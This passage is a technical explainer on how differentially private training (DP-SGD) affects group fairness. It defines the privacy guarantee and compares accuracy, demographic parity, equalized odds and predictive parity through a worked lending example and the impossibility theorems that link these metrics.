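# Evaluating Differentially Private Models on Several Fairness Metrics at Once

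## Differential privacy and the ways of measuring group fairness

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) lists data products of the US Census Bureau, Google, Facebook and Apple among its deployments. In machine learning the output is a trained model, and attackers can sometimes recover training records from it. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) cites an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system. Protecting against such attacks with differential privacy lowers the model's accuracy. Since 2019 researchers have also reported that accuracy falls more for some groups of people than for others, though whether a given evaluation finds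 this depends a good deal on which measure of fairness it uses.

### The privacy guarantee

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes a data holder's promise to each person in the data that letting a study use their data will not affect them, for better or worse, whatever other information is available. The formal version is slightly weaker because it allows an effect but bounds it.

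Take a randomized training procedure and two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single record. For a set $S$ of possible outputs, write $p_D(S)$ for the probability that training on $D$ produces an output in $S$, and $p_{D'}(S)$ for the same probability when training on $D'$. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of training sets and every $S$,

$$p_D(S)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,p_{D'}(S)+\delta .$$

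If your record is in $D$ and missing from $D'$, the probability of any outcome under $D$, such as the finished model recognizing your face with high confidence, is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability under $D'$, plus δ. The bound also holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller one means stronger protection. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and 22,000 at ε = 10. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the plain ε guarantee fails. Abadi and colleagues want δ to be below one divided by the number of records. This limit is sensible, since a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the guarantee with δ equal to exactly that value.

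Practitioners accept budgets that allow a factor of 22,000, a seemingly weak guarantee, partly because the bound covers the worst case and real attacks usually do less well. In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023) call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, while acknowledging that 10 is a widely used but previously undocumented goal. Above 10, in their view, the guarantee is not sufficient evidence of anonymity by itself. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) uses the same tiers for synthetic data.

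Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so nobody can determine ε by inspecting a finished model. The guarantee still holds after any later change to the model that doesn't use the private data again. An evaluator can therefore change the score above which a private model predicts "yes" without using more of the privacy budget, as long as the new cut-off isn't chosen using the training records.

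### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm draws a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that example. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters slightly. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, changes what happens between computing the gradients and updating the parameters. In the version of Abadi and colleagues, one step goes as follows.

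1. Draw a batch in which each of the $N$ training examples appears with probability $L/N$, and compute a separate gradient $g_i=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t,x_i)$ for every example in it.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$, the clipping norm: $\bar g_i = g_i/\max(1,\|g_i\|_2/C)$.
3. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise and divide by the expected batch size: $\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$.
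4. Update the parameters: $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\tilde g$, where η is the learning rate.

With $C=1$, clipping leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged and scales a gradient of length 12 down to length 1, keeping its direction. Clipping has to come before the noise because it caps how much one record can add to the sum, and noise scaled to that cap can then hide the record's presence.

Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, and a method called the privacy accountant adds up the total. The total depends on the accountant's mathematics as well as on the noise. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, where their accountant yields ε ≈ 1.26 and the best earlier theorem yields ε ≈ 9.34 for the same training run. Their analysis also implies that halving ε takes roughly twice the noise if the batch size and number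 of steps stay fixed.

Clipping and noise follow the same rule for all examples, but they harm some groups more than others. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces this disparity to differences in the groups' features, to clipping, and to imbalance in the data.

### Two groups and eight counts

Fairness can be defined for individuals or for groups. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar treatment, which fits quite naturally with differential privacy. The reported harm is to group fairness, which is measured by comparing some statistic between groups defined by an attribute such as sex or race.

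Imagine a lender whose model labels each applicant positive (grant the loan) or negative (refuse it). The true label is positive if the applicant would repay. Group a has 1,000 applicants and group b has 200. A confusion matrix counts the four combinations of true label and prediction, here once for each group:

| True label | a: accepted | a: refused | b: accepted | b: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
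| Would repay | 400 | 100 | 42 | 18 |
| Would default | 100 | 400 | 28 | 112 |

In the usual vocabulary, the 42 members of group b who would repay and get the loan are true positives. The 18 who would repay and do not get it are false negatives, the 28 who get it and would default are false positives, and the remaining 112 are true negatives. The base rate, the share whose true label is positive, is 50% in group a and 30% in group b. These eight numbers suffice for all the following rates:

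| Rate | Group a | Group b | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 3 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 35% | 15 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Precision | 80% | 60% | 20 |

A single model can have gaps ranging from 0 to 20 points, depending on the fairness metric. Here $A$ is the group, $Y$ is the true label and $\hat Y$ is the prediction.

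The accuracy gap is the difference in the share of correct predictions:

$$\left|P(\hat Y=Y\mid A=a)-P(\hat Y=Y\mid A=b)\right| .$$

Comparing accuracy across groups is the natural measure when people complain that a system works worse for their group, as with a face recognizer that keeps failing on dark skin. Its weakness is that accuracy combines false positives and false negatives. If few people in a group would repay a loan, a model that refuses all of them is highly accurate for that group but useless to those who would have repaid.

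Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates, and the demographic parity gap is the distance from that:

$$\left|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)\right| .$$

Demographic parity addresses the complaint that one group gets fewer of the loans, jobs or places. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. First, a lender could choose applicants carefully in group a and at random in group b, and still satisfy the criterion by accepting the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice when the lender has little training data on group b. Second, where base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect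 predictor, which in the example would accept 50% of group a and 30% of group b. Some evaluators report the ratio of acceptance rates instead of the difference, and set the threshold at 0.8, after the "80% rule" in discussions of US discrimination law. The lender in the example has a ratio of 35/50, or 0.7, which is below that threshold.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that take the true label into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

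$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=b) .$$

This is the criterion for the creditworthy applicant who would have repaid and did not get the chance. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for false positive rates, so that people who would default also face equal treatment across groups. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences:

$$\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\left|P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=b)\right| .$$

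The lender's equalized odds gap is 10 points, all of it from the difference in true positive rates. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. But the criterion treats the recorded label as correct, so if the label reflects past discrimination (a university's old admission decisions, for instance), equalized odds perpetuates it.

Predictive parity requires equal precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Its gap is

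$$\left|P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,A=a)-P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,A=b)\right| .$$

Prediction-based metrics address the complaint that the same label means different things in different groups. When four in five accepted members of group a repay but only three in five of group b do, a loan officer who notices will start to distrust the model's "yes" for group b. Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, count it as an advantage that evaluators can check these metrics right after the model decides. That seems too strong, since precision still needs the true outcomes of the people with a positive label. The narrower practical advantage is that a lender can eventually measure precision from accepted applicants' repayments, without needing to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, which it never learns.

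The choice between these criteria was central to a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova's analysis of the data supports both findings. A "positive" prediction in COMPAS means high risk and is bad for the defendant, whereas in the lending example it is good for the applicant, so false positive rates have opposite meanings for the people being scored.

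### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of group fairness criteria. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness, sorts most of them into three classes by the statistical independence condition each requires.

| Class | Condition | Representative here | Looser relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | $\hat Y\perp A$ | Demographic parity | The 80% ratio |
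| Separation | $\hat Y\perp A\mid Y$ | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity |
| Sufficiency | $Y\perp A\mid \hat Y$ | Predictive parity | (see below) |

Independence means that predictions have the same distribution across groups. Separation requires this only among people with the same true label. Sufficiency means that, among people who receive the same prediction, true labels have the same distribution across groups. Predictive parity is a partial form of sufficiency, because full sufficiency for a yes-or-no classifier also requires negative predictions to be equally reliable in both groups. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect model generally cannot satisfy any two of these three criteria at once.

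The table omits accuracy, although most of this literature started from that metric. Equal accuracy and equalized odds can each hold without the other, so equal accuracy is not strictly a weaker form of equalized odds, although the 2019 paper that set off the debate describes it that way. With base rate $p$, a group's accuracy is $p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\mathrm{FPR})$, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If two groups both have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, but their base rates are 50% and 30%, equalized odds holds exactly, while accuracy is 80% in the first group and 76% in the second.

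Most classifiers compute a score and label everyone above a threshold positive, so every rate defined so far depends on the threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC gap is the difference in AUC between groups. It shows whether the model ranks people equally well within each group, but not who gets the loan.

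Theoretical papers often prefer excessive risk, the rise in a group's average loss (the penalty that training minimizes) when the private model replaces the non-private one:

$$R_a=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta;D_a)\right]-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*;D_a),$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the private parameters, $\theta^*$ the non-private ones and $D_a$ the records of group a. Fairness in this sense means that privacy costs every group the same. A model that was badly unequal to begin with, and stays exactly as unequal, passes.

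### The 2019 experiments

The debate grew after Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) published *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. There was some earlier theory on equal opportunity, but Yao and Juarez (2025), in their survey *SoK*, credit the 2019 paper as the first to observe that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models with and without differential privacy on deliberately or naturally unbalanced data and compared the accuracy losses. They kept the privacy budget below 10 for most tasks.

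For gender classification, the training set had 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. The private model lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces. The test set of 5,000 images had the same proportions, so that loss was measured on only about 83 darker-skinned faces. For age classification, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained on 60,000 faces and split the results into 72 subgroups by age, gender and skin colour. Accuracy tended to be lower in the smaller subgroups. In an effect they summed up as "the poor get poorer", the subgroups on which the non-private model was already inaccurate lost the most accuracy.

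The sentiment task used 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At privacy budgets of 3.87 and 8.99, the private models learned the large group almost perfectly but fell well behind the non-private baseline on the small one. To speed up training, the experimenters added to 90% of the tweets a special emoji that marked both the sentiment and the dialect group. The result may therefore reflect how well a private model learns a rare symbol as much as how well it learns a dialect.

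Results on two other tasks were less clear. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the private model (ε = 4.67) nearly matched the baseline on large classes and did much worse on small ones, except for reptiles, a fairly small class on which it did well. The other task was to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with a larger privacy budget. The private model was worse than the baseline for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about equal for those with large vocabularies, and better for users with tiny vocabularies, whose posts consisted mostly of symbols that preprocessing had replaced with a single token.

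The clearest numbers come from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the experimenters cut the training images of the digit "8" from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. They compared it with "2", at a budget of 6.23:

| Training | Accuracy on "8" | Accuracy on "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-private baseline | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD | 77% | 98% |

The gap grew from 2 points to 21. Clipping alone and noise alone each gave 93% on the "8", so only the combination caused the large drop. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but used more of the privacy budget.

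Later work has supported the core observation, but its most quotable version, that minorities lose more accuracy under differential privacy, does not hold as a general rule. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, found an even larger gap between unbalanced classes: accuracy fell by 7 points for the well-represented classes and by 68 for the under-represented one. On two census datasets, however, the minority did not always lose more. In one comparison, men lost more accuracy than women, although the non-private model had been less accurate for women.

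Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured accuracy in all their experiments and left other notions of fairness to future work. They pointed out that criteria such as equal opportunity need an outcome that counts as an advantage, which their tasks lacked. In the digit and species experiments, the "group" is the true label. Every member of the group "8" is an 8, so the group's accuracy is the rate at which the model recognizes eights, and the group contains no other digits on which to compute a false positive rate. Among other criticisms, Santana de Oliveira and colleagues object to this mixing of groups and labels. Yao and Juarez report that many later studies still measured only accuracy, and Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) find the same in their review of the literature in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*.

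In the lender example, if private training leaves group a's results unchanged but adds 14 errors for group b, group b's accuracy falls from 77% to 70% and the accuracy gap grows from 3 points to 10. If the new errors are all refusals of people who would have repaid, group b's acceptance rate drops to 28% and the demographic parity gap widens from 15 points to 22. If they are all loans to people who will default, the acceptance rate rises to 42% and the demographic parity gap shrinks to 8 points. An evaluator who measured only accuracy could not tell these two models apart, so a finding on one metric may not hold for the others.

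## Why the fairness metrics cannot all hold at once

Suppose the lender improves its model until it accepts applicants with the same true label at the same rate in both groups. It accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Groups a and b now have 1,000 applicants each, of whom 500 in group a and 300 in group b would repay, so the base rates are 50% and 30%.

| True label | a: accepted | a: refused | b: accepted | b: refused |
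|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 100 | 240 | 60 |
| Would default | 100 | 400 | 140 | 560 |

The model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, so the equalized odds gap is zero. The accuracy gap is also zero, because the model classifies 800 people correctly in each group. But the lender accepts 500 people from group a and 380 from group b, a demographic parity gap of 12 points. Of the people it accepts, 80% repay in group a and about 63% in group b, a predictive parity gap of about 17 points. The lender has added no privacy noise. The demographic parity and predictive parity gaps both come from the difference in base rates.

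A factorization in del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes's *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the reason visible. There are two ways to write the joint distribution of labels and predictions within a group:

$$P(\hat Y\mid Y,A)\,P(Y\mid A)\;=\;P(Y\mid \hat Y,A)\,P(\hat Y\mid A).$$

The left side of the equation contains the error rates and the base rate, and the right side contains the reliability of the predictions and the acceptance rate. Equalized odds requires the error rates to match across groups, sufficiency requires the reliability to match, and demographic parity requires the acceptance rate to match. A developer can change all of these factors by changing the model, except the base rate, which is a property of the applicants. When the base rate differs between groups, at most one of the other three factors can match, apart from a few degenerate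 cases.

For yes-or-no predictions, most of the proof needs only two formulas. With base rate $p$,

$$\text{acceptance rate}=p\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{p\,\mathrm{TPR}}{p\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Assume equalized odds, so that both groups share one true positive rate and one false positive rate. Write out the acceptance rate for each group and subtract:

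$$\big(p_a\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p_a)\mathrm{FPR}\big)-\big(p_b\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p_b)\mathrm{FPR}\big)=(p_a-p_b)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

Demographic parity requires this product to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In the second case, the model accepts good and bad applicants at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about repayment. In the example, the product is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which matches the 12-point gap in the table.

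*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) derives the same product and applies it to a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of the applicants who are experienced workers repay on time, but only 10% of those who are young workers do. A classifier that accepts 30% of good and bad applicants alike satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but it turns away 70% of the good applicants in each group. If the true positive rate rises to 70% and the false positive rate stays at 30%, the classifier becomes useful and still satisfies equalized odds. It no longer satisfies statistical parity, because it accepts 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young workers.

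In another version of the bank, the classifier accepts 30% of each group and has a true positive rate of 70% in both. It shows that a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns good applicants. However, the false positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones. An evaluator who checked only acceptance rates and true positive rates would find no difference between the groups and miss that gap.

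The conflict is awkward for organizations that have no reliable labels, because they cannot measure error rates. Some Dutch assessments of profiling check whether a group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population, and Bargh and colleagues prove that this check is equivalent to demographic parity. If base rates differ between groups and the selection is better than chance, a system that passes the check must have unequal error rates. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining the base rates before relying on the check.

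The proof covers only binary labels. With three classes, an informative model can satisfy both criteria even when the mix of labels differs between groups. Suppose half of each group belongs to class 1, the other half splits between classes 2 and 3 in different proportions, and the model only detects class 1. Its predictions are informative, and its acceptance and error rates match across groups.

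### Equalized odds and predictive parity

Dividing the top and bottom of the precision formula by $p\,\mathrm{TPR}$ gives

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}}} .$$

Under equalized odds, FPR/TPR is the same in both groups. The factor $(1-p)/p$, the number of defaulters for each person who would repay, is larger in the group with the lower base rate, so that group must have lower precision. In the example, FPR/TPR is 0.25, and $(1-p)/p$ is 1 in group a and 7/3 in group b. Precision is therefore 1/1.25, or 80%, in group a and 1/1.58, or 63%, in group b.

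If base rates differ, a model with any true positives can escape the conflict only by having no false positives. Everyone it accepts then repays, and precision is 100% in both groups. (A model that accepts only defaulters also has equal precision, namely zero, but no lender would want it.)

Chouldechova proved this conflict by solving the same relation for the false positive rate:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}.$$

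In her COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. ProPublica found it was nearly twice as high. The tool also had a higher true positive rate for black defendants, which pushes the ratio up further. To keep predictive parity and remove the disparity ProPublica complained of, Northpointe would have had to detect a smaller share of the black defendants who did reoffend.

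At about the same time Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores between 0 and 1. They require calibration within groups, which means that among the people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70% are positive. They also require balance: the average score of the positives must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of the negatives. Call these averages $y$ and $x$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

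$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-p)\,x=p\,(1-y).$$

Both groups must satisfy this equation with the same $x$ and $y$. If their base rates differ, the only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which means the model gives every negative a score of 0 and every positive a score of 1. The metrics can therefore all hold only when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

When base rates differ, a model can satisfy both equalized odds and full sufficiency only if it is perfect (or wrong every time, in which case reversing its decisions would make it perfect). Having no false positives is easier to achieve but not enough, because sufficiency, like calibration, also constrains people with low scores. Suppose a lender accepts only people who will repay, but misses some of them at the same rate in both groups. Its precision is 100% in both groups, but a larger share of the refused applicants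 would have repaid in the group with the higher base rate, so a refusal implies a different chance of repayment in each group.

These proofs compare criteria for the same output. A lender can use a score that is calibrated in both groups and still make decisions that satisfy equalized odds, by setting a different cut-off for each group and randomizing some decisions if necessary. The lender then treats two people with the same score differently because of their group, which may be unacceptable or illegal. But an evaluator who measures calibration on the score and equalized odds on the decisions can find both gaps close to zero without contradicting the proofs.

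### Demographic parity and sufficiency

Sufficiency requires equal precision and equally reliable refusals. Let $q$ be a group's acceptance rate and $r$ the share of its refused applicants who would have repaid. The lender has either accepted or refused each person who would repay, so

$$p=q\cdot\text{precision}+(1-q)\cdot r .$$

Demographic parity makes $q$ equal across groups, and sufficiency makes precision and $r$ equal. The right-hand side is then the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The two criteria therefore cannot both hold when base rates differ. In that case, even a perfect model violates demographic parity, because its acceptance rate in each group equals that group's base rate. A model that accepts everyone violates sufficiency, because its precision in each group equals the base rate.

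The contradiction disappears if only precision must be equal. Suppose the lender accepts 300 people from each group, of whom 240 repay. The acceptance rate is 30% and the precision 80% in both groups, so the demographic parity gap and the predictive parity gap are both zero, although the base rates are still 50% and 30%. But 260 of the 700 refused applicants in group a would have repaid, compared with 60 of 700 in group b, and the true positive rates are 48% and 80%. An evaluator who reports precision but not the reliability of refusals will miss this disparity.

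Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that, for scores, demographic parity conflicts both with calibration and with the two balance conditions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan proved the three pairwise conflicts between independence, separation and sufficiency. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) restate all three results in *The Pokémon Theorem* and strengthen the one on separation and sufficiency.

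### Closing one gap and opening another

The lender can start from the model with equal error rates and try to remove the remaining gaps. The table gives the rounded results in points.

| What the lender equalizes | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Predictive parity gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 0 | 12 | 17 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 15 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Precision | 11 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
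| Acceptance rate and precision | 32 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

To equalize acceptance rates, the lender approves 120 more people from group b. It has no further information about the applicants it had refused, so it picks from them at random, and about nine in ten of the new borrowers default. Accuracy for group b falls from 80% to 70%.

To equalize precision, the lender needs a better model for group b, with a false positive rate of 8.6% instead of 20% and the same true positive rate as before. Accuracy for group b rises to 88%, but the demographic parity gap widens to 20 points because the model rejects 80 more people in group b who would have defaulted. The last row shows the results when the lender accepts 300 people from each group.

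The zero in the top right corner is a coincidence. Under equalized odds the accuracy gap is $|p_a-p_b|\cdot|\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{FPR}-1|$, which is zero here only because the TPR and FPR, 80% and 20%, add up to 100%.

### Small gaps on several metrics

Kleinberg and colleagues also considered the case where exact equality isn't required. They proved that calibration and balance can both hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The allowed departure from equal base rates or perfect prediction shrinks to zero as the violations do, but this doesn't settle what a tolerance of 5 points allows.

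For demographic parity and equalized odds, Matsui Smola and Smola give a usable number. The difference in acceptance rates always splits into three parts:

$$q_a-q_b=p_a(\mathrm{TPR}_a-\mathrm{TPR}_b)+(1-p_a)(\mathrm{FPR}_a-\mathrm{FPR}_b)+(p_a-p_b)(\mathrm{TPR}_b-\mathrm{FPR}_b).$$

The first two terms form a weighted average of the differences in error rates, so together they can't exceed the equalized odds gap. It follows that

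$$\text{demographic parity gap}+\text{equalized odds gap}\;\ge\;|p_a-p_b|\cdot|\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}|,$$

with the rates of either group on the right. For the lender with equal error rates this floor is 12 points, and its two gaps add up to exactly 12. It could divide them into 6 and 6 by accepting somewhat fewer people from group a. It could not bring both below 6 without making the model less informative.

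Matsui Smola and Smola tested how close real decision rules can get to the floor, using COMPAS and two sets of US income data. They used a linear program to find the best randomized cut-offs for each group. These cut-offs reached the floor as long as equalized odds held exactly, without any loss in the group that was harder to predict. Any further information came from the group that was easier to predict, and using it meant that equalized odds no longer held exactly. Methods that try to remove group information from the data before training were mostly well above the floor.

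Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are the best-known optimists. They asked how many models become available once practitioners accept a margin of error. For false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy they have a formula. With a margin γ on each metric and a base-rate difference Δ, the feasible share of all combinations of the two error rates is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{\Delta}-\frac{4\gamma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

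With a margin of 5 points and a base-rate difference of 20 points, the share is 75%. With a difference of 10 points it is 100%, because the accuracy condition excludes nothing once the margin is at least half the base-rate difference. The feasible combinations include useless models, such as one that flips a coin for every applicant, so a high share doesn't guarantee a useful model.

Replacing accuracy with precision makes the problem harder. Bell and colleagues counted solutions on a grid with steps of one percentage point, and the count rose from 3,640 to 199,314 as the margin grew from 0 to 10 points. The absolute counts depend on the grid, but their growth is informative. At a margin of 5 points, they found solutions for base-rate differences up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. Solutions were most plentiful when both base rates were near 50% and when precision was high.

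The lender's base rates are at the far end of that range, and a solution exists. With true positive rates of 80% in group a and 85% in group b, and false positive rates of 14% and 9%, precision is 85% and 80%, and no gap exceeds 5 points. But to stay within these margins, the model must accept good applicants more often and bad ones less often in the group with the lower base rate. If the model is worse for that group, as it was for group b in the original lending example, the margins help little. The solution also has a demographic parity gap of 15 points, which is allowed because Bell and colleagues left demographic parity out of their three conditions.

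The experiments on real data covered five datasets, with 32 combinations of predicted outcome and sensitive attribute. For each combination, an optimizer searched for a selection of people that kept all three gaps small while 30% of those selected were false positives. It failed at every selection size for only 3 of the 32 combinations. The size of the base-rate difference did not alone determine whether it succeeded. The optimizer found no solution for a Ukrainian school test in German, where base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. On a US task about travel times, the difference between racial groups was larger, but base rates ranged from 49% to 69%, and the optimizer found solutions for selections of 5% to 55% of the people.

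The optimizer used the true labels to choose people, which a deployed model cannot do. The experiment shows that a fair selection usually exists, but Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that makes such a selection is an open problem. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites their work as evidence that impossibility results often overstate practical trade-offs, but showing that a fair selection exists only weakly supports that claim. The paper also gives the number of datasets in their work as 18 instead of five.

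Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, built a method that tries to reduce the gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. It adjusts the scores of a finished model in these steps:

1. Sort the scores into bins.
2. For each group and each pair of bins, choose a probability of moving a person from one bin to the other. The aim is to move people as little as possible while keeping all three gaps below chosen tolerances in every bin.
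3. Move new applicants at random according to these probabilities.

The predictive parity condition is a ratio, which makes the optimization hard. Hsu and colleagues rewrote the problem as an integer program, so a standard solver can solve it and report how far its answer may be from the best one. The method requires every bin to contain members of every group. It also limits how far and how often scores may move, and ensures that the share of positives never falls from one bin to the next higher one.

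In one comparison on test data, with tolerances of at most half the original gaps, the demographic parity gap fell from 2.1 to 1.1 points and the equalized odds gap fell from 3.3 to 1.4. AUC hardly changed, at 0.83. The predictive parity gap rose from 14.7 to 15.5 points, a change well within the noise. In another comparison, it fell from 10.9 to 9.9. Hsu and colleagues describe the inconsistent results on predictive parity as a weakness and suggest calibrating the model first.

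The gaps Hsu and colleagues report are also not comparable with those in the lending example, because they measure the largest difference in any single bin, whereas an acceptance rate adds up all the bins above the cut-off. If five bins are accepted and each contains a share of group a that is 1 percentage point larger than the share of group b, the gap is 1 point by their measure and 5 points in acceptance rates. Small gaps on the binned metrics can therefore occur alongside a larger gap in the decisions.

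### Comparing with a baseline instead of zero

A demographic parity gap of 12 points in a private model may not come from privacy, since the lender with equal error rates has the same gap without any noise. To isolate the effect of differential privacy, an evaluator has to compare the private model with a non-private baseline on the same test set. Both models then face the same base rates, so any change in the gap must come from their predictions. If the gap is 12 points for the baseline and 15 for the private model, the change to explain is 3 points.

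The three-part split of the acceptance rates shows how much of a gap goes with the base rates. Of the original lender's demographic parity gap of 15 points, 5 come from its unequal true positive rates and 10 from the base rates. (Swapping the roles of the groups in the formula changes the split to 3 and 12, so it is only a rough guide.)

Even a gap of zero on every metric would not certify the model as fair. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ, a model that satisfies any finite list of criteria will fail some other criterion. That criterion may be a strange function of the applicants' data that nobody has reason to care about, so the theorem is a better argument against fairness certificates than for adding more metrics.

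Comparing gaps alone can also mislead, because the lower bound on the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps depends on how informative the model is. The bound falls as the true and false positive rates approach each other, and reaches zero when the model's predictions don't depend on the applicant. A private model with smaller gaps than its baseline may be fairer, or it may only be worse at telling applicants apart. The evaluator needs each group's true and false positive rates under both models to determine which.

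## How privacy noise can improve one metric and worsen another

Clipping and noise harm some groups more than others because groups differ in the size of their gradients and in how many of their members lie near the decision boundary, where the model's prediction switches from negative to positive. Each fairness metric measures a different part of the resulting errors, so a private model can be fairer than its baseline on one metric and less fair on another.

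### Clipping turns the update

An example usually has a large gradient when the model is badly wrong about it, which happens more often in groups that are rare or hard to predict. Clipping shrinks these gradients the most, so it changes the direction of learning as well as the speed.

A training step for a model with only two parameters can be drawn as a move on a map. In this example, the batch contains three applicants from group a and one from group b. Reducing the error on each applicant from group a calls for a move of 1 unit east, and reducing the error on the applicant from group b calls for a move of 12 units north. The sum is 3 units east and 12 north, mostly in the direction that helps group b. A clipping norm of 1 shortens the northward move to 1 unit, so the sum becomes 3 east and 1 north. The clipped step is about a quarter as long and is turned 58 degrees towards the direction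 that helps group a.

In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu describe the same turn towards the group with small gradients. They also bound the error in the average gradient of a group $k$ for one batch:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\tilde G_k-G_k|\;\le\;\frac{1}{n_k}\cdot\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\;+\;\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}\max(0,\,|g_i|-C).$$

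Here $G_k$ is the group's true average gradient, $\tilde G_k$ the private version, $n_k$ the number of group members in the batch, and ε the privacy budget for this step. The bound assumes Laplace noise, which is easier to analyse than DP-SGD's Gaussian noise. The first term comes from the noise and shrinks as $n_k$ grows. The second is the average length that clipping removes from a gradient. In the unbalanced digit experiments, a batch of 256 images contains about 28 images of a "2" and two or three of an "8", so the noise term is about 12 times larger for the "8".

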